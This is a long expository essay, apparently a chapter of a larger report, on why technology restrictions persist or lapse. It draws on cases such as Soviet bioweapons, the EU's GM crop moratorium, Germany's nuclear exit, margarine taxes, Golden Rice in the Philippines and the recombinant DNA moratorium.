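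Soviet scientists could tell themselves that they were only keeping up with the United States. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were also hiding a biological weapons programme until he visited their former facilities in 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested that the United States may have encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports about its weapons research. His suggestion is hard to confirm, and Soviet military leaders had their own reasons to want the weapons.

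In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

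### What decides between stopping and hiding

A government that runs a technology can stop it easily because one order can reach everyone working on it. It can also easily hide continued work because the same officials control the money, the staff and the records. South Africa, for example, built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before President de Klerk told the public about them in 1993.

Governments can more easily hide activities that leave little trace. Instruments thousands of miles away can detect a large underground nuclear explosion, but equipment for growing anthrax looks much like equipment for making vaccines. Small nuclear tests fall between the two, which is why the argument about Lop Nur has been so hard to resolve.

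Cheating can also be riskier when people outside the programme's chain of command are able to expose it. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a CIA scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. Secret disobedience can therefore happen in a democracy too, though this case was tiny beside the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature or press that could investigate Biopreparat, so foreign governments had to wait for someone to defect.

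A government has less reason to cheat or resume when it can meet the same need in another way, as American weapons laboratories do with simulation. An alternative alone is not enough, however. The Soviet Union could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, but its leaders still wanted biological ones. They thought they were unlikely to be caught, and at least some of their scientists thought the other side was cheating. Greater openness would have addressed both problems, but it would not have kept Finland or Poland in the landmine treaty, because they already knew what Russia was doing.

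## Why do some rules outlast the alarm that produced them?

Most rules stay in force until someone acts to end them, whereas public alarm fades unless new events keep it going. A restriction can therefore last for years after most people have stopped worrying about the danger. Finland and Poland, for example, had to give formal notice to leave the landmine treaty, and the ban would have continued to apply to them if they had done nothing.

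In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how alarm rises and fades, and called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. Experts and campaigners know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
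4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created in the second stage usually survive.

Downs based his idea on impressions of American politics, not on measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by comparing 79 Gallup polls with 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve policy areas, and activity peaked a decade later in four others. In five areas where they could compare activity before and after a peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Part of that increase may reflect the growth of the federal government.

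Some evidence suggests that alarm can fade within months. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Perko, Turcanu and Gennen (2012), in *Media reporting and changes in public opinion after Fukushima*, found that two Belgian newspapers covered the accident heavily for a few weeks and then lost interest in most aspects of it. By about November 2011, Japanese people considered the economy a more important issue than the earthquake, even in the region it had struck, according to *Mass Media Coverage on Climate Change Issues and Public Opinion in Japan*.

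### What rules have that alarm lacks

A rule often comes with an agency whose staff have jobs, budgets and procedures that do not depend on the news. Governments also tend to replace such agencies rather than close them. Peters and Hogwood found that a third of the federal government's organisational changes in agriculture in the 1930s created something new, while 82 per cent of those in the 1940s replaced something that already existed. By then, officials and the people they served had benefits to lose.

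Officials also have reason to be cautious because, as AI Impacts points out, people blame regulators who approve something harmful but seldom blame them for refusing something useful. Suppose a product would do as much good if safe as harm if unsafe. Someone weighing both outcomes equally would approve it if the chance of harm was below 50 per cent. A regulator who expects only a tenth as much credit for a success as blame for a failure would approve it only if the chance was below about 9 per cent.

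Repealing a law can be harder than passing it, because many people have to agree and the alarm that once united them has gone. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, argues that American checks and balances turn each financial crisis into a "one-way regulatory ratchet", in which rules tighten after an alarm and do not loosen when it passes. People often use the term for American nuclear safety rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required agencies to write 398 rules. Four years after it passed, they had finished 52 per cent and had not yet proposed 24 per cent. Much of the rulemaking therefore took place after the panic was over.

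Firms that opposed a rule may stop fighting it once they have paid to comply. Suppose compliance costs a company $100 million at the start and $2 million a year afterwards. Blocking the rule before it takes effect would save the company both costs. Once the company has spent the $100 million, repeal would save it only $2 million a year and would let new competitors enter without that initial expense.

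The economic historian Robert Higgs made a broader version of the ratchet argument. He found that American government grew abruptly during the world wars and the Great Depression, then shrank, but usually not to the size it would have reached at its earlier rate of growth. New agencies and court precedents survived each crisis, and some laws did too. In 1917, for example, Congress gave the president wartime powers over gold and foreign exchange, and President Roosevelt used the same law to close the banks in March 1933. Higgs also thought that living under emergency controls changed people's beliefs, because officials got better at running the controls and many citizens found them less alarming than they had expected.

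Nobody can observe how government would have grown without those crises, so the size of the effect Higgs describes is uncertain. His argument is also about government as a whole and does not explain why one rule survives and another disappears.

### GM crops in Europe

European alarm about GM food followed a scandal over beef. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe later that year, when many people no longer trusted officials who said food was safe. By the late 1990s, majorities in several countries disapproved of GM development and protesters repeatedly wrecked field trials, according to Herzog and Parson.

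The EU approved its last GM product under the old rules in October 1998. In June 1999 twelve of its fifteen governments announced that they would hold up further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, tracing and labelling. Approving a crop required a qualified majority in a weighted vote of the member governments, so the twelve could maintain the freeze without passing any law.

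The EU never admitted that there was a moratorium and described the delay as normal caution. Because the moratorium was undeclared, it had no end date, and nobody had to say what evidence would end it. Herzog and Parson note that this was one reason the moratorium did little to settle the dispute about risk.

New laws in 2001 and 2003 required the labels and tracing that governments had demanded, and the recently created European Food Safety Authority took over much of the risk assessment. The laws also let the European Commission approve a crop if governments could not agree. The Commission used this power in spring 2004 to allow imports of a GM sweetcorn, which ended the freeze, but the rules were permanent. Many food companies had already changed their recipes to avoid GM ingredients, and the labels gave them a reason not to go back.

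The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the freeze had caused undue delay, and that six EU countries had banned particular GM products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and did not object to the EU requiring approval before sale. The freeze had already ended, so the ruling left the permanent rules unchanged.

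The national bans also survived because the Commission could not make a country lift one if enough other governments objected. In March 2009, 22 of the 27 governments voted against forcing Austria and Hungary to allow a GM maize. Nine countries were still blocking cultivation in 2013, according to Herzog and Parson.

Fear of blame seems to have mattered too. In February 2014, 19 of the EU's 28 governments opposed letting farmers grow another insect-resistant maize, but they fell short of the weighted majority needed to reject it. That left the decision to the Commission, which was supposed to approve the maize but never did.

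In 2015 a new EU law let governments ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy, or social and economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions asked the seed companies to exclude their territory, and no company objected. Governments no longer had to argue that a crop was dangerous, so new evidence of its safety could not easily overturn a ban that had originally been based on risk.

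In late 2014, a bargain was taking shape in which countries could keep their bans on GM crops and the EU would approve new ones more easily. Governments got their bans, but the EU has not approved a new GM crop for cultivation since a starch potato in 2010. The potato's maker, BASF, announced in January 2012 that it would stop developing GM crops for the European market. The only GM crop that European farmers still grow is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the freeze. Its area peaked in 2013 at just under 150,000 hectares, about 1 per cent of the EU's maize, and nearly all of it was in Spain.

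Europe nevertheless imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soya meal a year, mostly GM, to feed its livestock. Farmers have no affordable replacement for that much protein. Shoppers rarely notice, because meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no GM label. When European ports turned away American soya in 2009 because it contained traces of unapproved maize, feed importers pressed for a change. In 2011 the EU began to tolerate traces of up to 0.1 per cent in feed, but not in food. In October 2015 the European Parliament overwhelmingly rejected a plan to let countries ban GM imports as they could already ban cultivation.

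Meanwhile, public concern appears to have fallen. In a 2010 EU survey, about two-thirds of people said GM food worried them, while in 2019 only about a quarter chose it from a list of food concerns. The surveys asked the question differently, so the real fall was probably smaller.

The ban on growing GM crops has outlasted much of the alarm partly because few Europeans notice any loss from it. A farmer who cannot plant a GM variety can usually plant another, and a seed company can sell in the Americas. A ban on GM feed, by contrast, would have cost livestock farmers a great deal of money within months, and they were already organised.

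### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power before Fukushima. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new reactors and limited how much electricity the existing ones could produce. Angela Merkel's government kept the ban on new reactors but in late 2010 extended the lives of the existing ones by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident happened about three months after the extension took effect.

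Merkel suspended the extension within days and had the seven oldest reactors shut down. Later that month the Greens won control of the state of Baden-Württemberg. On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted 513 to 79 to close all the reactors in stages by the end of 2022. Lawmakers wrote the closure dates into law less than four months after the accident, while public concern was still high.

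In September 2012 Japan's government announced a goal of ending nuclear power by the 2030s but did not write it into law, and the government elected that December dropped the goal.

Germany's nuclear companies adjusted to the closing dates by no longer ordering fuel for use after 2022 and by planning their staffing around the closures. The plants also went without the full safety review that would have been due in 2019. The owners had sued over the 2011 law, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion to end the disputes. By the time public opinion changed, the companies that would have gained most from a reversal in 2011 had settled their claims and had little wish to start again.

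Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut gas deliveries to Germany. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that August, 41 per cent of people wanted to keep Germany's last three reactors for a few more months, another 41 per cent wanted to use nuclear power for longer, and 15 per cent wanted to close the reactors on time. But the Greens, who had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, ran the economy and environment ministries. In March, officials there had advised against an extension because of the shortage of fuel and the missing safety review.

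Keeping the reactors open required a new law, so people who wanted them closed only had to block or limit that law. The coalition argued for months before Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered that all three could run until 15 April 2023, and parliament changed the law to match. They closed that day, fifteen weeks late. In another ARD poll that month, 59 per cent of respondents thought the closure was wrong and 34 per cent thought it was right.

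If the 2011 law had let the reactors run until parliament voted to close them, they might well have stayed open in 2023. Alarm about Fukushima was only one cause of the exit, because the accident restored a policy that already had a party, a movement and an earlier law behind it. That support is probably why opponents could not undo the policy as easily as Merkel had undone the 2002 limits.

### Rules that loosened or disappeared

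Other research suggests that government programmes are less permanent than the ratchet argument implies. Lewis (2002) found that 62 per cent of the American agencies created since 1946 had closed by 1997, and that agencies were more likely to close when their opponents gained power. That figure probably overstates how much policy ended, because another agency can take over a closed agency's work.

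Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, reached a similar conclusion about federal programmes. They studied 2,059 programmes set up between 1971 and 2003 and found that cuts and closures were more common when the party controlling Congress changed, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In a Niskanen Center discussion of the research, a speaker put the chance of termination at about 1 per cent a year during a programme's first decade, and at about 15 per cent within 20 years. Programmes that survive the first decade or so are safer. These figures cover spending programmes as well as restrictions, and spending programmes have recipients to defend them.

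Laws that voters pass directly may last longer. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a post about research on American state referendums, gives a policy a half-life of about 50 years. On average, about 1.4 per cent of surviving policies disappear each year, with a higher risk in the early decades.

Agencies also change their rules without repealing them. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2017) traced 183 rules on workplace safety, toxic chemicals and broadcasting, and found that agencies had revised 73 per cent of them at least once. Regulated companies prompted many of the 462 revisions. Some were minor corrections, and a revision can tighten a rule as well as loosen it. Revisions may also help a rule survive, as the exemption for gene-edited crops may do for Europe's older GMO rules.

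Full repeal is rarer, even under governments that want it. American agencies add thousands of rules a year and seldom remove old ones, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation*. The second Trump administration reported 129 deregulatory actions for each new regulation over its first eight months. But it counted only major rules as new regulations, and its deregulatory actions included withdrawals of guidance documents and of rules that had already lapsed, according to Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026).

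Congress can cancel recent rules more easily, because the Congressional Review Act lets a simple majority in each house do it and a minority in the Senate cannot block the vote. Government Executive reported that Republicans used the act against 16 rules in Trump's first term, Democrats against three under President Biden, and Republicans against 22 in Trump's second term by April 2026. Older rules can be undone too, as when the Trump administration repealed the Obama-era finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had supported federal limits on emissions.

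Most rules stay in force until lawmakers repeal them, but a rule with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Polls in 2004 found that most Americans still supported the ban, but Congress let it expire. Romano recommends sunset clauses for financial laws because lawmakers would know more by the time they voted again. She also thinks companies would lobby less fiercely if they knew they would get another chance.

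Sunset clauses do not guarantee that a rule will end. Congress repeatedly renewed surveillance powers it had granted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some lasted until 2020. Politicians can also remove the clause. At the end of Trump's first term, the health department adopted a rule that would have ended its regulations automatically unless officials reviewed them, but the Biden administration withdrew that rule before it took effect.

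### Which rules ratchet?

The clearest difference is what happens when nobody can agree.

| Rule | Result if nobody acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU approval of GM crops for growing | Farmers could not plant the crop | No new approval since 2010 |
| Germany's 2011 exit law | Reactors closed on fixed dates | The last three closed fifteen weeks late |
| US ban on some semi-automatic weapons | The ban expired | It expired after ten years |
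| US surveillance powers after 2001 | The powers expired | Congress renewed them for years |

A rule can also survive even if the default is against it, when someone with influence needs it. The surveillance powers lasted because officials who used them pressed for renewal. With GM feed, the default favoured restriction, since importing an unapproved crop was illegal, but a large industry needed the soya and kept getting the approvals.

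Rules are also easier to loosen if the body that wrote them can revise them alone. NIH could relax its recombinant DNA guidelines without asking Congress, whereas keeping Germany's last reactors open took an act of parliament. The stated reason for a rule can also help it last. Europe's national bans on growing GM crops became harder to challenge once governments could cite farm policy instead of a risk.

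## Who keeps a restriction in place, and who tries to end it?

American officials kept their surveillance powers, and European livestock farmers kept their GM feed, because they had a lot to lose and were already organised. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little. When a campaign changes a rule, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others.

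If repealing a rule is worth $1 million to a group and the campaign would cost $100,000, the group's size affects whether anyone will pay for it. Four firms would gain $250,000 each, so any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign, but a million households would gain only a dollar each, so nobody would pay. A restriction can therefore survive even when it does more harm than good. If it costs 50 million households $3 a year each and brings 10,000 producers $10,000 a year each, the country loses $50 million a year, but few households will notice.

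Ten thousand producers is still a large group, and any one of them could leave the lobbying to the others. Olson argued that large groups organise when members get something that outsiders do not, such as cheap insurance. For example, a cooperative that farmers join to sell their milk can also lobby for them.

### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether few or many people receive the benefits and whether few or many bear the costs. If only people with a large stake organise, a restriction's chance of lasting depends on which of these combinations it falls into.

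| Who gains from the restriction | Who pays for it | Wilson's name | Likely course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | Lasts until some other group gets a large stake in ending it |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Needs an alarm or a determined campaigner to pass, and those who pay try to weaken it once attention fades |
| A few | A few others | Interest-group politics | Both sides keep fighting, and often make a deal |
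| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Follows public opinion, or stays because nobody bothers to end it |

After Boeing gave up its supersonic airliner, the benefits and drawbacks of the American ban on supersonic flight over land were both spread across many people. The ban spared millions of people sonic booms, and those it disadvantaged were mostly scattered travellers who might have liked a faster trip.

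A restriction can also move from one row to another. DuPont opposed limits on CFCs while it expected to pay for them, and supported them once it expected to profit from the replacements. Wilson stressed that people act on the costs and benefits they perceive, so a scandal or a new study can change support for a rule before anyone's income changes.

### Margarine

Margarine laws began as client politics. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès patented margarine, a cheap butter substitute made from beef fat, in 1869. It reached American shops in the 1870s, and some dealers coloured it yellow and sold it as butter. Dairy farmers feared losing customers, but they also had a fair complaint about fraud. According to *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*, from the free-market think tank Georgia Public Policy Foundation, seven states had prohibited margarine by the mid-1880s and 17 regulated its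 packaging and labels.

Dairy farmers were a large group, since millions of American farms kept cows, but butter dealers and farm organisations already had ways to coordinate. States such as New York and Wisconsin also had many dairy farmers whose votes politicians needed. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged retailers $48 a year for a licence to sell it. A shop that sold a thousand pounds a year therefore paid nearly five cents a pound in licence fees, more than the tax.

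In 1902 Congress raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent. The higher tax applied even to honestly labeled margarine, so preventing fraud cannot fully explain it. Some people broke the law, including a bootlegger who, according to Reason's *The Butter Battle*, was in federal prison by 1915. Manufacturers legally avoided the higher tax by selling white margarine with a capsule of dye for customers to knead in at home.

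The balance changed when margarine gained support among farmers. Manufacturers had learned to use vegetable oils, including imported coconut oil. In the 1930s Congress taxed coconut oil, and several states taxed margarine made with foreign ingredients. Manufacturers switched to American cottonseed and soybean oil, which gave cotton farmers in the South and soybean farmers in the Midwest a reason to fight the margarine taxes. Butter shortages in the Second World War also got more households used to margarine. In March 1950 President Truman signed the repeal of the federal tax on yellow margarine. American Heritage's *Time Machine* describes the tax as plain protectionism by that point.

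State laws took longer to disappear. Minnesota legalised yellow margarine in 1963, and Wisconsin, the leading dairy state, was the last to do so in 1967. Until then, Wisconsin residents drove to Illinois to buy it. Most states kept their margarine taxes longer than their colour bans because they wanted the revenue, according to Kenney, in *Minnesota’s Margarine Battles, 1885–1975*. State treasuries had become another beneficiary of the restrictions, and Minnesota and North Dakota kept taxing margarine until 1 July 1975.

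Canada, which grew no cotton, was stricter than the United States. It banned margarine altogether for most of the period from 1886 to 1948, and Quebec kept its ban on yellow margarine until 2008. *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré 1999) uses interest-group theory to compare the two countries.

### The musicians' recording ban

Well-organised supporters of a restriction sometimes fail to stop the technology. Around 1930, sound films put thousands of American theatre musicians out of work. By the early 1940s, radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in place of live bands, usually without paying the musicians again. On 1 August 1942, James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, ordered the union's members to stop making records for commercial companies.

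The union faced another small group with a lot to lose, since RCA Victor, Columbia and Decca made most American records. They had recorded as much as they could before the deadline, and they reissued old records, including a 1939 performance by Frank Sinatra with Harry James's band that became a hit in 1943. Singers did not have to belong to the union, so companies recorded them with choirs instead of bands. Listeners could still hear new songs played live on the radio.

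Decca depended on popular hits and settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia belonged to groups that also owned broadcasting networks, and they held out until November 1944. The companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund that hired musicians for free public concerts.

The union won that payment, but the ban did not make records less important in American music. Record sales roughly doubled between 1945 and 1946. In 1947 Congress prohibited employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled, and after a second ban in 1948 an independent trustee took over the payments.

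The union could withhold its members' new performances, but it had no power over old recordings, singers or what listeners wanted. Records were also scarce during the war because the government had limited the supply of shellac, the resin manufacturers pressed them from, so Petrillo's ban explains only part of the dip.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice would mainly benefit poor children, who cannot organise to campaign for it. Around 1999 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, scientists in Switzerland and Germany, altered rice so that the grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make measles and diarrhoea deadlier. The inventors arranged for poor farmers to get the seed at no extra cost and to be allowed to save it for replanting. No company could expect to earn much from selling it, so none had a strong reason to pay for a long fight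 over approval.

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. PhilRice, the government's rice research institute, led a trial rollout with the International Rice Research Institute. The rollout had reached 1,305 households by the end of 2023, out of an eventual target of one million, according to *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (Zagado, Romero and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by staff of the two institutes. In the paper's survey, 97 per cent of 694 households that had received free samples said they would add the rice to their diet.

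Opponents had been organising for years. In 2017 MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, joined Greenpeace in asking regulators for a hearing before any field trials, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024). Neither group stood to make much money from a ban, so their campaign does not easily fit Olson's theory. Wilson argued that people also join organisations because they believe in a cause. Philippine law also helped them, because public interest groups can ask for a writ of kalikasan, a court order to protect the environment, on behalf of other people.

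On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the planting permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant eggplant. The judges found no scientific consensus on whether the crops were safe or harmful, and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to introduce them, Bautista reported in *CA stops GMO production*. They also found that regulators were waiting for developers or the public to report problems instead of monitoring the crops themselves.

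In August 2024 the court kept the ban on the two crops but withdrew an order that would have halted new applications for all genetically modified organisms (GMOs). It withdrew the order because growers and importers of other GMOs had not had a chance to be heard (Kershen, *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*, 2025). GM corn, which farmers had planted for two decades, covered 741,000 hectares by February 2025 (Manila Bulletin, *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo*, 2025).

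PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In May 2025 Kershen, who favours agricultural biotechnology, thought the appeal had apparently suspended the ban, but in December Manila Bulletin reported that the ban was still in effect. In May 2026 Zagado and colleagues still listed the legal case among the obstacles to expansion.

Another crop from the same two institutes has gone further. In April 2026 regulators approved the planting of a GM rice with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, ran workshops for Philippine judges with the seed company Bayer in 2025 and with an industry association in 2026. Supreme Court representatives attended the second. The technology's supporters are therefore organised too, though the companies among them sell other crops.

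### What has the delay cost?

In 2016, 133 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, and Golden Rice in particular, according to *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a 2026 review. Supporters of Golden Rice often cite global deaths from vitamin A deficiency, which the review puts at 266,000 a year. A study in *The Lancet Global Health* led by Gretchen Stevens estimated about 106,000 deaths in 2013, more than 95 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. How many of these deaths Golden Rice would prevent depends on who would eat it and whether they already get vitamin A from capsules or other food.

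The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of opposition to golden rice. They assumed that the rice had been available since the early 2000s, but the first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the Philippine project, argued in 2016 that disappointing field results had delayed it more than activists had. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blamed regulation.

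Opponents doubt that the rice would do much good. MASIPAG says its beta-carotene content is low and inconsistent, and that vegetables are a more dependable source. Other groups cited research from India suggesting that the beta-carotene breaks down quickly in storage. Zagado and colleagues measured rice two months after harvest and calculated that it could still supply at least 30 per cent of the average vitamin A requirement for children. That answers part of the objection, but the rice's developers took the measurements, and no large trial has shown how much the rice would reduce deficiency in families that eat it every day.

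The opponents' evidence that Golden Rice is harmful is weaker. Food safety agencies in the United States, Canada, and Australia and New Zealand found no safety problem with it, and the opponents have no comparable estimate of how many people it would hurt. Their stronger argument was that nobody was monitoring the crop properly, and the court agreed.

### Income, identity and distrust

Calestous Juma surveyed almost 600 years of disputes over new technologies in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He argued that people mostly oppose a technology because they expect to lose income, a way of life or control over decisions, and seldom because it is new.

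Opposition is mainly about income if payment or a new source of earnings would end it. Petrillo's union let its members return to the studios once the companies paid. The animal traders who formed the Horse Association of America in 1919 also had an income to protect. Juma observed that they could not improve horses as fast as engineers improved tractors, so they advertised the virtues of horses. One leaflet called the mule "the only fool-proof tractor ever built", according to *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress*. The association printed a million copies of its publications a year, but the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode think the Depression did more than the association to slow the spread of tractors.

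Money does less to settle a dispute about identity. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), a MASIPAG organiser said that company-owned seeds would replace traditional ones and could trap small farmers in debt. The debt argument fits Golden Rice poorly, because farmers may save its seed. But Simon Chua, a farmer quoted in Solidagro's *International Day of Action against Golden Rice* (2024), also objected to outsiders deciding what Filipinos should grow, and free seed does not address that objection.

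Distrust differs from other objections because people may accept a technology if someone they trust has checked it. Filipino rice farmers had reason to be wary. From the 1960s, governments promoted new high-yielding rice together with chemical insecticides. In the 1990s, researchers at the International Rice Research Institute, which had bred many of those varieties, found that the insecticides had damaged farmers' health and that spraying often did not pay. The monitoring that the Court of Appeals ordered could reassure people worried about safety, but it would not satisfy people who oppose the seed because of who controls it.

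Opponents of a technology who have an income to protect can also be right about its harms. The English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–16 correctly expected mechanisation to reduce the pay of skilled workers. In the 1880s, the American dairy lobby said margarine was unhealthy. It had no good evidence for this, and margarine was then mostly beef fat, but the partly hydrogenated oils that manufacturers later used turned out to raise the risk of heart disease.

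## Does new evidence end a restriction?

As with the opponents of Golden Rice, proof of safety could satisfy some supporters of other restrictions but not all of them. This division matches Herzog and Parson's distinction between risk management and conflicts of principle. A risk-based restriction guards against a possible harm, while a taboo-based one forbids an act that its supporters consider wrong however safe it is.

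One way to tell whether a restriction rests on a worry about risk or on a moral objection is to ask its supporters what finding would change their minds. Someone who fears that altered bacteria will escape from a laboratory and spread can name an experiment that would settle the matter, but someone who thinks it is wrong to clone a person cannot.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg postponed the experiment, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

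By 1973 other researchers had a quick way to join DNA from different sources and copy it in *E. coli*. Berg then led a committee that published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Some researchers thought the committee was exaggerating, but all of them complied, according to Herzog and Parson.

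In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for using weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the last morning he called for a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed that it should. The moratorium had lasted seven months and ended before anyone had shown whether the experiments were dangerous.

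NIH published detailed guidelines in July 1976 that set four levels of laboratory security, the highest of which required airlocks and a shower on leaving. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers doing riskier experiments had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, later wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", since the experiments scientists feared most could have shown whether their fears were justified.

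Much of the reassurance therefore came from other work. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, and British researchers presented evidence at Asilomar that it was unlikely to pass new genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb such arguments. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists reviewed the evidence at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting DNA would not turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic.

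In 1977 scientists discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals. Animal cells cut out the copies of these stretches before making a protein, but bacteria cannot, so a random piece of animal DNA would seldom make a working protein in *E. coli*. The discovery came from work on a common respiratory virus and did not depend on the restricted experiments.

NIH also tested the danger directly by putting the whole DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. The scientists had to work in a maximum-security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and a local resident sued to stop them. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Critics stressed that a few versions did infect mice when injected. Those versions were far less infectious than polyoma itself. The results appeared in March 1979, after NIH had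 begun to relax its rules.

Commercial interest grew alongside the safety debate. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech started in April 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach.

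Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by having chemists synthesize the insulin gene. NIH was worried that natural animal DNA might carry unknown viruses, and the synthetic gene contained no unknown DNA. By September 1978 the company's bacteria were producing human insulin. A Harvard team that used natural human DNA had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory.

The order of events suggests that commerce added urgency but did not decide the outcome. The moratorium ended before Genentech existed, and NIH proposed looser guidelines in September 1977, three months before the company announced its first human hormone. NIH could not force companies to follow the guidelines, but they had a reason to comply. Congress was considering bills that might have been stricter, although none became law.

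NIH's revised guidelines, released in January 1979, greatly eased the requirements for research with the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, according to a note on *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*. The change came a year and a half after the Falmouth workshop. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on NIH's advisory committee for this research, blames the delay on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the rules, which made every proposal to relax them look like a violation. By about 1982, local institutions were handling the little oversight that remained.

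In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set the field back by two or three years at most. He may be biased, since he served on the committee and admired it, but the dates support his estimate. Genentech's partner Eli Lilly won American approval to sell genetically engineered insulin in October 1982, only eight years after the moratorium began.

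### Human cloning

David Baltimore, who opened the Asilomar meeting, excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique from the agenda, according to Yi. People were already arguing about both. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1973 medical magazine that promised "No Brave New World but Brand New Medical Potentials". The narrow agenda probably made the restriction easier to lift, because participants could settle much of what remained with data. Experiments on *E. coli* could not have answered the protesters who chanted "we will not be cloned" at a National Academy of Sciences forum in 1977.

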